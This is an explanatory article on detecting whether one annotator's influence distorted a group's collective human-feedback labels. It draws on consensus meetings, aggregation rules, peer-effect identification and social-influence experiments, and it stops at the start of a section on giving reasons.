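# Detecting whether one annotator's views distorted a group's collective human feedback labels

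## How groups of raters produce a shared label

Human feedback is the practice of training or testing an AI system on judgements of its outputs by people called raters. A company often assigns several raters to the same output and stores a single answer for all of them, called the group label. Some raters answer independently, while others can see their colleagues' answers or discuss disagreements before the company records the label. When raters influence each other in this way, the group label may reflect the opinion of one forceful or senior member while appearing to be the judgement of several people.

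A rater of Google's AI told the journalist Varsha Bansal, for a September 2025 report in the Guardian, that when two raters' answers did not match, they held a consensus meeting to settle the difference. In practice, the rater said, the "more domineering" of the two made the other change their answers. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies the human work behind AI, commented that social dynamics play a part in such meetings, and that people with more cultural capital or more motivation may sway the decision. Google said that ratings do not directly affect its models. It had said much the same in a December 2024 statement to Engadget for *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, adding that ratings in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. If that is right, a bad consensus meeting would mislead Google about the quality of its product without directly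 training the product. This is one worker's account, and it does not show how often answers changed in these meetings or whether they changed for the worse.

### From a prompt to a trained model

Many developers train language models on raters' judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) divides the standard procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three stages. The procedure starts with a prompt, such as a request to explain compound interest. A language model writes two responses, and a rater reads both and marks the better one. The recorded choice is a preference label.

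Once the developer has enough of these labels, it trains a second model, the reward model, to score responses by predicting which ones raters would prefer. The developer then adjusts the original language model so that its responses earn higher scores. At this stage, the reward model scores responses that no rater has read, using patterns it learned from the labels. Skewed labels can therefore affect how it scores responses well beyond those the raters labeled.

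People still do much of this work. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, platforms such as Mercor and Surge recruit coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to grade AI outputs for developers including OpenAI and Meta.

### Why one item gets several raters

Raters often disagree. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 raters from a graduate computer science course judge 720 items, with two raters per item. The two raters gave the same preference on 59% of items and picked opposite responses on 19%. On the rest, one of them had no preference. Trained specialists do not seem to agree much more often. In MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every item. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. *Diverging Preferences*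 (2024) applied a stricter test to the same dataset, leaving out items on which nobody had more than a slight preference, and still found that raters disagreed about the better response on about 39% of pairs.

The usual remedy for one rater's mistakes is to ask more raters, but this depends on their judging separately. Suppose there is a right answer and each rater finds it 70% of the time. If three raters judge separately, the majority is right about 78% of the time, because one rater's mistake rarely coincides with another's. With five raters, this rises to about 84%. Now suppose that two of the three always go along with the third. Every vote is unanimous, which makes the labels look certain, but the group is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single rater.

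An item may also have no right answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which disagreement comes from ambiguous wording, differing interpretations or differing values. In such cases a second rater adds another view, whereas the arithmetic above assumes that the second rater checks the first. The choice of raters can then affect the label even without any discussion. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref items on which both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers agreed with each other, and found that the two pairs chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. A surprising group label is therefore weak evidence that one rater influenced another, since a different choice of raters can also produce one.

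### Turning several judgements into one

Majority vote is the most common rule for combining ratings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes three to five ratings per item and a majority vote as standard practice in AI evaluation. According to the Google study it covers, capturing the real range of opinion generally takes more than ten ratings per item. When three raters split two to one, the group label reverses if one rater in the majority switches sides.

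Averaging suits tasks in which raters also mark how strongly they prefer a response, and developers often drop outlying scores first. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five raters independently scored each pair of responses from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero on the scale. The team kept the three scores closest to one another. If those three spanned more than two points, the team discarded the item. Otherwise, it averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number.

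Trimming of this kind protects the group label from one careless or eccentric rater. It does much less against a persuasive one. Take five raters whose private labels, meaning the labels they give before seeing or hearing anyone else's, are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The closest three are 1, 2 and 2, and the group label comes out as 2, in favour of response 2. Now let the rater who gave −2 talk one of the others round from 2 to −2. The scores become −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2, the closest three are the negative ones, and the group label is −2. One person changed their mind and the verdict reversed. The rule also discarded, as outliers, the two raters who had stuck to their preference for response 2. (The example is invented. Wang and colleagues' raters worked separately, and the point is only what the same rule would do with labels from a group that talks.)

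Under adjudication, another person, usually a reviewer or team lead, looks at the conflicting answers and decides. This makes one person's influence official, so that person's identity can be recorded. In discussion to consensus, the raters talk until they agree, and it is the only one of these methods that requires at least one rater to change their answer. Discussion can improve labels because a rater who missed a factual error in a response may learn of it from a colleague, which is the kind of persuasion the method is meant to allow.

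### How one member's view reaches the others

Raters most obviously influence each other's labels in consensus meetings, but a rater can pick up a colleague's opinion long before any meeting. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli et al., 2020) gives the fullest description of daily practice, based on fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. The work it describes, such as outlining dents in cars, differs from comparing two chatbot responses, so the study is a guide to how such workplaces run but provides little evidence of how often preference labels go wrong.

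Review is one stage where workers see other workers' labels. In Buenos Aires, some workers labelled the images and others confirmed or corrected the labels. This kind of check can catch sloppy work, but a reviewer who starts from an existing label is not forming a separate opinion. The vendor for *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series as Wang and colleagues', put every rating through at least two human reviews.

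At a company in Sofia, a man whom the researchers called Ali chose the workers for a project labeling pictures of damaged cars. He translated the client's instructions into Arabic for workers who spoke little English, answered questions in a chat channel, and reviewed the finished pictures every day. When workers' labels were visibly inconsistent, he called them into the office to work on the labels together. The company's founder called these sessions "alignment meetings" and gave a reasonable defense of them, saying that in her experience most problems came from people reading the same instructions differently. Even so, one person's reading of the guidelines could influence every label in the project without any open conflict.

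Meetings can have this effect even when they don't concern a particular item. For *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a researcher spent 160 hours observing two data centres in 2022 and sat in on team meetings, task walk-throughs and regular debriefs on clients' new instructions. An opinion voiced at a debrief can settle in advance how raters label a whole class of items. Crowdworkers who never meet may still talk to each other, because they have community forums independent of the platforms (*Whose Ground Truth?*, 2021).

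A rater's seniority probably sways a group more than how loudly they argue. Miceli and colleagues found that workers mostly took doubts to their superiors instead of debating them with each other. A reviewer asked the team leader, who asked the quality analysts, who asked the client. One reviewer had been certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected the work, and she concluded that she had been wrong. *Whose Ground Truth?* describes how this leads workers to see the client as better informed and to try to judge from the client's standpoint when they might otherwise have resolved the ambiguity themselves. So the member who sways a group may be a lead whom everybody assumes knows the answer, and the raters may not experience this as pressure.

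Wang and colleagues' data may show the same effect on a larger scale. Raters managed by one vendor, Scale AI, tended to call a response "better", while those managed by another, Translated, leaned towards "slightly better". The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, openly or not, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that Translated's raters may have had easier prompts. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

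A rater who can see an earlier answer can copy it without any discussion, and several raters who put the same item to the same chatbot will agree even though none of them judged it. Wang and colleagues banned such tools for that project. The ban was probably wise. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relayed a report by the news site 404 Media on the people who rate OpenAI's outputs, under a headline that accused them of cheating with AI.

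Working conditions add to the pressure on raters to agree with each other. One contractor told Bianet that a client had cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Engadget reported that Google's contractors could no longer skip most prompts outside their expertise, and raters who are out of their depth have good reason to defer to a partner who sounds sure. The vendor for *HelpSteer2* removed ratings by people who consistently agreed too little with others. This is a sensible way to filter out careless work, but it makes disagreement risky for raters who know about it.

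### What the records keep

Some datasets preserve a fair amount of detail about individual ratings. Wang and colleagues had every rater write a sentence or two justifying each choice. MultiPref carries an identifier for every rater, 227 of them in the training portion, and *RE-PO* (2025) used these to estimate how reliable each person was. Such identifiers are less common than one might expect. Jha wanted to compare groups of raters across four datasets but had to drop two. In PRISM, no two people had judged the same item, and the public release of HelpSteer2 has combined scores and no rater identities.

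Even a complete set of identified labels may not show one member's influence if the team recorded them only after a consensus meeting. Every member's label is then the same, and the file looks just as it would if all of them had agreed from the start. The private labels are lost, as is any record of who spoke first and who gave way. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the members agreed independently. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), which they attribute partly to filtering out outlying scores and heavily disputed items.

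*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long passages of machine-written text, and finds that 202 of them did not report how the researchers handled disagreement between raters. The other 82 used majority vote (31), averaging (20), a consensus process (14), one rater's answer (4) or some other method (13). Fewer than half of the 284 reported any measure of agreement. Among papers that gave the number of raters, three was the most common, so in many of these studies one person was a third of the panel.

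Miceli and colleagues' fieldwork gives little reason to assume that commercial training pipelines keep better internal records than researchers published in these academic evaluations, although they may. At the companies they visited, nobody recorded who had made decisions about the data or by what criteria, and they proposed that every dataset come with a statement of who resolved discrepancies. Few of the 284 papers are likely to meet that standard, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all. A paper that stated only that its raters had settled their differences by discussion would have counted among the 82.

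## Telling distortion from persuasion and honest agreement

When three raters leave a meeting with the same answer, one may have pressured the others into it, one may have pointed out a mistake the others had missed, or all three may have agreed beforehand. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs a definition of influence. The auditor then has to decide which kinds of influence distort the label, which depends on what the developer wants the label for.

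### The label the group would have given

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe compare two chatbot answers about a child's medicine. Ana says she prefers response 1, and the other two then choose it as well. Her influence on this item is the difference between the labels they gave after hearing her and the labels they would have given if she had stayed silent. If Ben and Chloe would have chosen response 1 anyway, Ana had no influence on this item, even if she talked at length.

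"Silent" here means that Ana still votes but nobody else learns how she voted. Removing her from the group altogether could change the group label because her vote would be missing, even if she hadn't influenced anybody. If Ben prefers response 1 and Chloe prefers response 2, for example, Ana's vote decides the majority, as any voter's might.

We can observe the label the group chose after Ana spoke, but not the one it would have chosen had she stayed silent. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, describes the same problem in research on schooling, where nobody can observe what a person who left school would have earned by staying on. Repeating the meeting with Ana silent would not help, because Ben and Chloe would remember what she said. Their private labels are the best substitute available, but they only show what each of them thought before anyone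 spoke. Even without hearing from Ana, Ben and Chloe would have talked to each other and might have reached a different label.

An auditor can try to estimate Ana's influence across many items by comparing those on which she argued with those on which she said nothing, but this comparison may mislead. In an invented example, a group labels 100 items on which one response is more cautious than the other. Ana argues for the cautious response on 60 of them and says nothing on the other 40. Her colleagues choose the cautious response on 45 of the 60 (75%) and on 20 of the 40 (50%). The 25-point difference may overstate her influence, because she may speak up mainly when the cautious response is plainly better, and her colleagues would then have chosen it without her.

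These records prove very little without an assumption about when Ana speaks. If she had kept quiet on all 100 items, her colleagues might have chosen the cautious response on as few as 20 or as many as 80, because nobody knows what they would have chosen on the 60 items where she spoke. If she had spoken on all 100, the range would be 45 to 85. Her effect therefore lies between minus 35 and plus 65 percentage points. Manski found that evidence of this kind is always compatible with no effect. If a coin toss had decided when Ana spoke, the 40 quiet items would be a fair sample of all 100, and the 25-point difference would be a rough but unbiased estimate of her effect.

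### How one rater changes another's label

Ana can change Ben's label in several ways. She might point out that response 2 gives an adult dose. Ben can check this against the text, and he would change his label just as readily if a stranger told him. She might instead give a reason that leaves room for judgement, such as that a worried parent should read the warning signs before the explanation. Ben might also give way while still thinking that response 2 is better, because Ana is his team lead or because she raises the matter a third time when everyone wants to go home. Or he might see her answer on his screen and click the same one without reading either response.

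The records rarely distinguish distortion from persuasion or honest agreement. If Ben first labeled response 2 privately, the records will show the same change from that label to his label after discussion, whether Ana corrected him or wore him down. If he copied her, he may never have formed a view of his own, and there will be no change.

One way to tell whether Ben was swayed by a superior's reasons or by their rank is to ask whether he would have switched if a new colleague had said the same thing. In practice the two influences are often mixed, because a superior may really know better. At the companies Miceli and colleagues visited, for example, superiors could ask the client.

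Influence on a label is distortion when it happens in a way the label's purpose does not allow. Pressure and copying usually count as distortion, and correcting a misreading almost never does. Whether argument and deference to rank count depends on what the label is for.

### What the label is for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that a developer may give raters. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the wider public. Coyne mainly discusses how developers should choose and instruct raters, check their work and combine their answers, but the same distinction helps to settle how raters may properly influence each other's labels.

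One of Coyne's examples is whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain a song lyric that contains a slur. Response 1 prints the word and response 2 masks it with asterisks. Ben and Chloe privately prefer response 1. Ana prefers response 2 and gets them to agree, so the group label is a unanimous vote for masking.

If the developer wants raters to apply its own policy, the right label is the one the designers would have chosen. Ana helps if she reports that a designer asked for masking at last week's briefing, but she distorts the label if she presents her own taste as company policy. The others may reasonably defer to her rank if she is the one who talks to the designers. The designers can also overrule all three raters, and in Coyne's view they have no reason to let a rater's answer stand once they disagree with it.

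The developer might instead want to know what the community thinks of printing the word, in which case Ana, Ben and Chloe are like respondents in a poll. Before the meeting, one in three preferred masking, which is the proportion the developer hoped to learn. Afterwards, all three prefer it. Even if Ana argued honestly and well, she has distorted the result, because it no longer reflects how people who have not met her would react. Three people are far too few for a poll, but the same reasoning would apply to 300. For questions about community standards, Coyne recommends recording a proportion and warns against using agreement between raters as a test of quality.

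If the question were instead a factual one, such as whether response 1 quotes the line correctly, Ana could help everyone by playing the song. The harm would come if the others copied her answer without checking, because the developer would count three checks when only one took place.

Under the authority model, the developer hands the decision to a panel that Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature". Legislators are supposed to argue, so Ana may change minds with reasons but not with her rank. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has any authority just by being a rater. A panel can acquire authority if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers agree to respect its decisions. If the panel follows its most senior member, it loses most of its claim to that authority. Even a truthful report of what the designers want threatens the panel's independence, though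 it was useful when raters were applying company policy.

The same reasoning covers the other routes:

| What Ana does | Applying the designers' policy | Evidence about a fact | Evidence about community views | Authority to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a misreading | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Argues for her view | Acceptable if she argues about what the designers want | Acceptable | Distortion | Acceptable |
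| Relies on rank | Acceptable if she knows the designers' wishes better | Distortion, unless her rank reflects expertise | Distortion | Distortion |
| Lets others copy her | Distortion, though harmless if she is right | Distortion | Distortion | Distortion |
| Casts her own vote | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The column that applies depends on the question. Coyne would treat a medication dose as a matter of fact and a chatbot's tone as largely the designers' business. The question of who won the 2020 US election has a factual answer, but Coyne thinks that deciding whether a chatbot should answer it calls for democratic input, so that decision belongs in the authority column.

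Developers don't always make clear what they want from raters. According to Coyne, OpenAI's researchers stated openly in 2022 that they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and they answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, which fits that purpose. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel. Coyne sees this as a minor case of a developer working against its own aim, though he allows that it may have been necessary in practice. Discussing hard cases with raters was acceptable at OpenAI but doubtful at Anthropic because the two companies wanted different things from their raters.

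In its written instructions, OpenAI asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless but didn't explain by whose standard, which made the instructions less clear than its stated aim. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters so often disagree. An auditor should therefore ask the developer to state the purpose of the labels before anyone examines them. Otherwise the developer can later call any awkward finding persuasion. If nobody at the company knows the purpose, the auditor can look for clues in the wording of the task. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests that the developer wanted the designers' view, while a question about what most people would find offensive suggests that it wanted the community's.

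### Other reasons why raters agree or switch

Raters can agree suspiciously often, or change many labels, even when nobody has influenced them. The best check for most of the alternative explanations is to look at people who had no contact with Ana, which could be another team at the same company or a fresh panel of raters who never met the original group and who label the same items privately.

The simplest explanation for a group's agreement is that the items were easy. If one response answers the question and the other is gibberish, everybody picks the same one, and a fresh panel will agree about as much as the original group did. It is more suspicious if the original group agrees just as often on items that split the fresh panel, or if its members keep making the same unusual mistake.

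Raters with a shared background may also judge items the same way. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes Venezuelan image labelers whose apparent errors came from differences between Spanish and English, because some translated words covered a slightly different set of objects. Two such labelers could agree with each other and differ from everyone else without having met. To test for this, an auditor can compare Ana's team with people of similar background elsewhere, but matching them by age and gender may not be enough. In one hate speech study the paper reviews, race helped predict disagreement, while gender and education did not. People's social media use and whether they thought toxic content was a problem helped predict it a great deal.

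Fleisig and colleagues also warn against assuming that a rater far from the average is the biased one. A member of the community that a post is about may know more about its context than the other annotators do. If Ana disagrees with the others at first and then persuades them, she may have either distorted the label or corrected it.

A revision to the guidelines can change many labels at once. In an experiment that Fleisig and colleagues cite, people judged the same items, such as outfits, either by whether they had certain features or by whether they broke a rule against those features, such as a dress code. People were less likely to say that an item broke the rule than that it had the features. If a guideline revision is responsible for a shift, labels should change soon after it in every team that received it. This is harder to judge if Ana explained the revision to her team, as Ali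 did for the image labelers in Sofia. In that case, it helps to compare her team with teams that heard about the same revision from somebody else.

Raters also learn as they work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people look for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues aimed at adolescents. Each person labeled 30 texts, then 174 or 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. On average, raters kept only about 65% of their original technique labels. They kept about 75% for showing disappointment, but only 41% for the vaguer technique "liking". On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, raters' agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.442. Agreement between different raters was 0.319 in the first round and 0.327 in the second, a difference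 that could easily be due to chance.

So people can change a third of their labels without meeting to discuss the texts. The figure does not carry over directly to preference labels, since choosing among 20 overlapping techniques is harder than choosing between two responses. Some of the change may also not have been learning. The raters attended a question-and-answer session after the first round, and although the organizers avoided example texts, a shared interpretation could have spread there. As evidence of improvement, Markiewicz and colleagues report that a language model did slightly better when given examples from the second round (0.536 against 0.521 with 30 examples). But they scored the model against labels that the same raters had made between the two rounds, so the higher score may partly reflect the group's habits.

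If raters are learning, their labels should move closer to the right answer on items with a known answer, and the same change should appear among raters who never worked with Ana. Ana's influence should instead move her colleagues' labels closer to hers, including on items she gets wrong.

Shared working conditions could bias a whole workforce in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. If strained raters produce a fraction *f* of the labels, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting response by *δ*, the share of all labels favoring that response rises by *f* × *δ*. For example, if they produce 20% of the labels and their preference shifts by 15 percentage points, the overall share rises by 3 percentage points. Hiring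 more raters under the same conditions does not remove this bias.

These numbers are illustrative. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but has no results yet, and most of the public evidence on strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, which are different jobs from comparing chatbot responses. The paper predicts that labels will drift during a work session, shift more on distressing topics, and change in many raters at once when policies or workloads change. Labels that stayed stable after allowing for topic, model version and guideline changes would count against the hypothesis. Strain should affect Ana's colleagues whether or not they hear her opinion, whereas her influence should be strongest among those who do.

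### Answers that were never stable

Some raters change their answers because they had no firm opinion to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had scored the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot replies. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, small differences in wording had a similar effect. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

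An annotator who labels inconsistently can appear to have been persuaded by a colleague. Suppose that on a certain kind of item, Ana always prefers response 1, while Ben chooses it three times out of four, more or less at random. When Ben relabels the items on which he first disagreed with Ana, he will switch to her choice 75% of the time, even if they never talk. An auditor who looked only at those items would wrongly conclude that Ana was very persuasive. The auditor can avoid this mistake by also counting the items on which Ben first agreed with her. He will switch away from her choice on a quarter of those, and because there are three times as many of them, the switches in each direction cancel out.

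The remedy is to have raters label some items twice with no discussion in between. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their first answer. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. If Ben switches much more often after meetings than on his own, and mostly towards Ana's labels, instability is a poor explanation. Instability and persuasion can also work together, since a rater with no firm opinion is probably easier to sway.

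Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which US-based raters scored English prompts for harm. As in Jha's comparison of experts with crowdworkers, the choice of raters changed the result even though no one changed their mind.

In the researchers' simulation, which repeatedly drew panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11, so some of the flips may have little to do with removing bad answers. Their measure of inconsistency is also open to question because it compares a rater's scores for different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm. Someone who distinguishes sharply between mild and serious cases can therefore look inconsistent. The more consistent raters also gave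 harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so leaving out the others makes the panel stricter as well as more consistent.

### Why similar labels do not show who influenced whom

Suppose the auditor has only the final labels and finds that the members of Ana's team label more like each other than like other raters. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed why this pattern is weak evidence of influence and called the difficulty the reflection problem. In the 2006 lecture, Manski compared it to watching a person and their reflection move almost simultaneously. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors could never learn by watching whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or something else moved both.

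A team's final scores can be the same whether or not its raters influenced each other, as a simplified version of Manski's model shows. Each rater scores a response for harm from 0 to 100, and the final score is the rater's own leaning plus some fraction *β* of the team's average final score. If *β* is zero, the raters don't influence each other. When a team's final scores are 50, 60 and 70, *β* could be zero, and those scores would be the raters' own leanings. But *β* could also be one half and the leanings 20, 30 and 40, because half the team average of 60 adds 30 to each. In that case, the raters' influence on each other made the team much stricter. Only a record of what the raters thought beforehand would distinguish the two cases.

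Assigning raters to teams at random rules out the possibility that like-minded people chose to work together, but teammates still respond to each other at the same time. *Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment* (Zeng, 2026) offers a way to separate the effect of what peers do from the effect of what they are like. The method assumes that nothing else, such as a bad briefing, affected the whole group after it formed. If something did, the researcher needs further data or assumptions to tell its effects from peer influence. Zeng applied the method to the personalities of university students in study groups. For some traits, the students' characteristics seemed to make their peers more like them, while the peers' responses to each other's current behavior partly offset this. A modest overall resemblance can therefore be the net result of two larger, opposing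 effects.

If timestamps show that Ana labeled an item an hour before Ben did, his label cannot have caused hers, but he may have told her his opinion before either of them labeled it. Manski cautioned that timing helps only if the researcher knows how influence travels. Manski also pointed out that people cannot respond to behavior they do not know about, so an auditor should establish that Ben could have seen or heard Ana's answer before concluding that it influenced his. Even then, Manski thought that records of behavior were too weak to support strong conclusions by themselves, and that researchers would also need controlled experiments and people's own accounts of why they acted as they did.

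## How strongly one member can sway a group

Psychologists have run experiments on group influence since the 1950s, mostly with tasks much simpler than comparing two chatbot responses. Their results give an auditor a rough idea of how much influence to expect before looking at any labels, but only some of them concern a single forceful person. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, for example, tested whether a unanimous majority could sway one person, and other researchers have studied groups that drift together without a leader.

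### One or two people against the rest

In 1969, Serge Moscovici and two colleagues tested whether a small minority could make a group misname a color. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes how groups of six looked at slides that were all blue and differed only in brightness. Two members of each group were confederates, who secretly worked for the researchers and called every slide green. The other four were ordinary participants, and they answered "green" 8.42% of the time, against 0.25% in groups without confederates. According to the revision site tutor2u, the study involved 172 women and each group saw 36 slides. The four participants in each group would then have given 144 answers in total, of which about 12 on average were "green".

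The confederates had to be consistent to have this effect. When they said "green" on only two thirds of the slides, the participants said it 1.25% of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from the rate in groups without confederates.

In this experiment, two people influenced a group of four, and the two always agreed with each other. In 1976, Moscovici and Lage compared this minority influence with majority pressure. Participants answered "green" 10.07% of the time when two consistent confederates faced four participants, and 40.16% of the time when four consistent confederates faced two. The majority was about four times as effective, though "green" was plainly wrong in both cases.

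Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, tested a situation closer to that of a single forceful rater. They paired each participant with one confederate, who always answered first and said "green". The participants were 46 students at the University of Paris. Ten of them formed a comparison group and answered only in private. The experimenter told some of the others that most people in earlier studies had seen green, and told the rest that only 18.2% had. "Green" answers rose by about 5% in both groups, and nearly all of them came from about five people.

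Most participants kept to their own answers, while a few gave in repeatedly. If raters behave similarly, a team-wide average could hide one rater who nearly always follows Ana. Participants also generally said that the confederate had not influenced them, and for most of them this was true of the answers they gave aloud.

Moscovici believed that a minority's real influence shows up later and in private, a process he called conversion. After the 1969 sessions, participants named the colors of discs ranging from blue to green. Those who had sat with the consistent confederates called the discs green starting at a bluer shade than the comparison group did, and this shift was most common among people who had not agreed with the confederates in public. If raters convert in this way, a colleague's influence would show less in the labels they give at a consensus meeting than in those they give privately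 afterwards.

Moscovici and Personnaz acknowledged, though, that these participants may only have picked up the habit of saying "green", so they used afterimages in their own experiment. Afterimages are the colors people see on a white screen after staring at a color. A blue slide leaves a yellow-orange afterimage, and a green slide leaves a red-purple one. The confederate never named the afterimage colors aloud, so the participants could not repeat them. Participants who thought the confederate held a minority view reported afterimages closer to red-purple, especially after she had left the room.

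Other researchers failed to reproduce this pattern. *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* reports similar shifts whether the confederate represented a minority or a majority, which suggests that people were looking at the slide more closely. An auditor has reason to check whether a colleague influenced a rater's later private labels, but the evidence that minorities have a special hidden effect is poor.

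Persistence can also backfire. Butera and colleagues cite research in which consistent dissenters had less influence in close-knit groups, especially when the group could easily reject them. In experiments on political issues, Mugny gave people texts by minority groups that took the same position in either rigid ("absolutely") or more flexible ("rather") language. The flexible texts usually won more open agreement. A rater who sounds reasonable may therefore change more labels than one who seems domineering to colleagues.

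### When raters can see each other's answers

People can influence each other without arguing. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 participants factual questions and had them estimate each answer five times. Between rounds, some participants saw the average of the others' estimates or the full list, while a comparison group saw nothing. Those who saw other people's answers gave estimates that were closer together and became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

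The groups in this experiment had no leader, yet everyone converged. An auditor therefore has reason not to blame Ana for close agreement among raters who could see each other's scores, since they might have agreed just as closely without her.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested what happens when one person's answer reaches more people than anyone else's. They asked online participants to estimate quantities, such as the calories in a meal. Some participants were randomly assigned to networks where everyone had similar reach, others to networks where a central member's estimate reached the rest, and a comparison group saw no one else's estimates. Networks without a central member became more accurate when participants revised their answers, whereas networks with one were more likely to move further from the truth.

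An invented example shows why a rater's position in the group matters so much. Five raters score a response for harm from 0 to 100. Ana gives it 80 and the others give it 40, 50, 50 and 60, for an average of 56. If each rater sees the average of the other four scores and moves halfway towards it, the scores move closer together but the group average stays at 56. If Ana's colleagues instead see only her score, while she sees the average of theirs, and everyone again moves halfway, the colleagues give 60, 65, 65 and 70, and Ana gives 65. The average rises to 65 because Ana's original score now has half the weight in it instead of a fifth, although she was no more persuasive than anyone else.

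If all members have equal reach and are equally willing to change their estimates, the group's average stays the same. For a group with equal reach to become more accurate, as Becker and colleagues' groups did, the members closer to the truth have to change their estimates less than the others. That seems plausible when people who know more about a question are also less willing to change their answers.

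In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) treats whether a network has a central member as the main feature determining the crowd's accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) disagree that this feature alone determines accuracy. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, they reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total and found that the effect of a central member also depends on people's initial estimates. In the example above, Ana's central position helps if the right score is 70 and does harm if it is 50. Her influence is equally large in both cases, so an auditor cannot infer from a large influence that the labels got worse.

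Becker and colleagues assigned the central position at random, so their result does not depend on central people being unusually confident or senior. In annotation work, however, central people often are unusually confident or senior. For example, Ali, who coordinated the image labelers in Sofia, had both a central position and authority.

### Speaking first

Some older research suggests that the first person to speak has an advantage. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1987 study in which the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than its members' combined earlier opinions did. But people who choose to speak first may be more assertive, and might have won the argument whenever they spoke.

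To separate the two, Stelmakh and colleagues ran an experiment during paper review for ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference. Reviewers first score each paper on their own. They then read each other's reviews and the authors' reply, and discuss the paper in writing before more senior reviewers decide whether to accept it. The researchers picked 1,544 papers that looked borderline and had received differing scores.

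For 755 of these papers, chosen at random, they asked the most favorable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most critical one to contribute. For the other 789, they asked the most critical reviewer to open and the most favorable one to contribute later. They asked both reviewers each time because asking only one might have changed who joined the discussion as well as who spoke first. They did not tell the reviewers about the experiment.

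The most favorable reviewer opened the discussion on 53% of papers when asked to go first and on 9% when asked to follow. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the group where supporters were asked to go first and 25% where critics were. This was the opposite of the expected effect, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.122).

The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher when supporters were asked to speak first, so the request probably raised a paper's chances by 1 point at most. It changed who spoke first on only about 44% of papers, so actually speaking first could have helped somewhat more, but still by only a little over 2 points.

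On a scale from 1 to 6, supporters who opened a discussion lowered their own score by 0.10 on average, and critics who opened one raised theirs by 0.20. The average score across all reviewers moved by only 0.01, whether a supporter or a critic opened the discussion. Reviewers' scores also moved closer together by about the same amount in both cases.

This is good evidence against a large effect of speaking order, but it does not rule out dominant reviewers. The most favorable reviewer joined the discussion of 79% of papers in both groups, so a reviewer who swayed colleagues no matter when they spoke would not have produced a difference between the groups. The reviewers had also written their own opinions and read everyone else's before the discussion began. Raters who record a private label before meeting are in a similar position, unlike a rater who first hears about an item from Ana.

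When someone speaks may matter more than who goes first. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a partly randomized trial from 1992 in which people swayed their group when they spoke after a general discussion but before anyone had made a concrete proposal. By then they had some idea of what the others thought. In a consensus meeting, that person might be the rater who listens for a few minutes and then suggests a label.

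### When people give reasons

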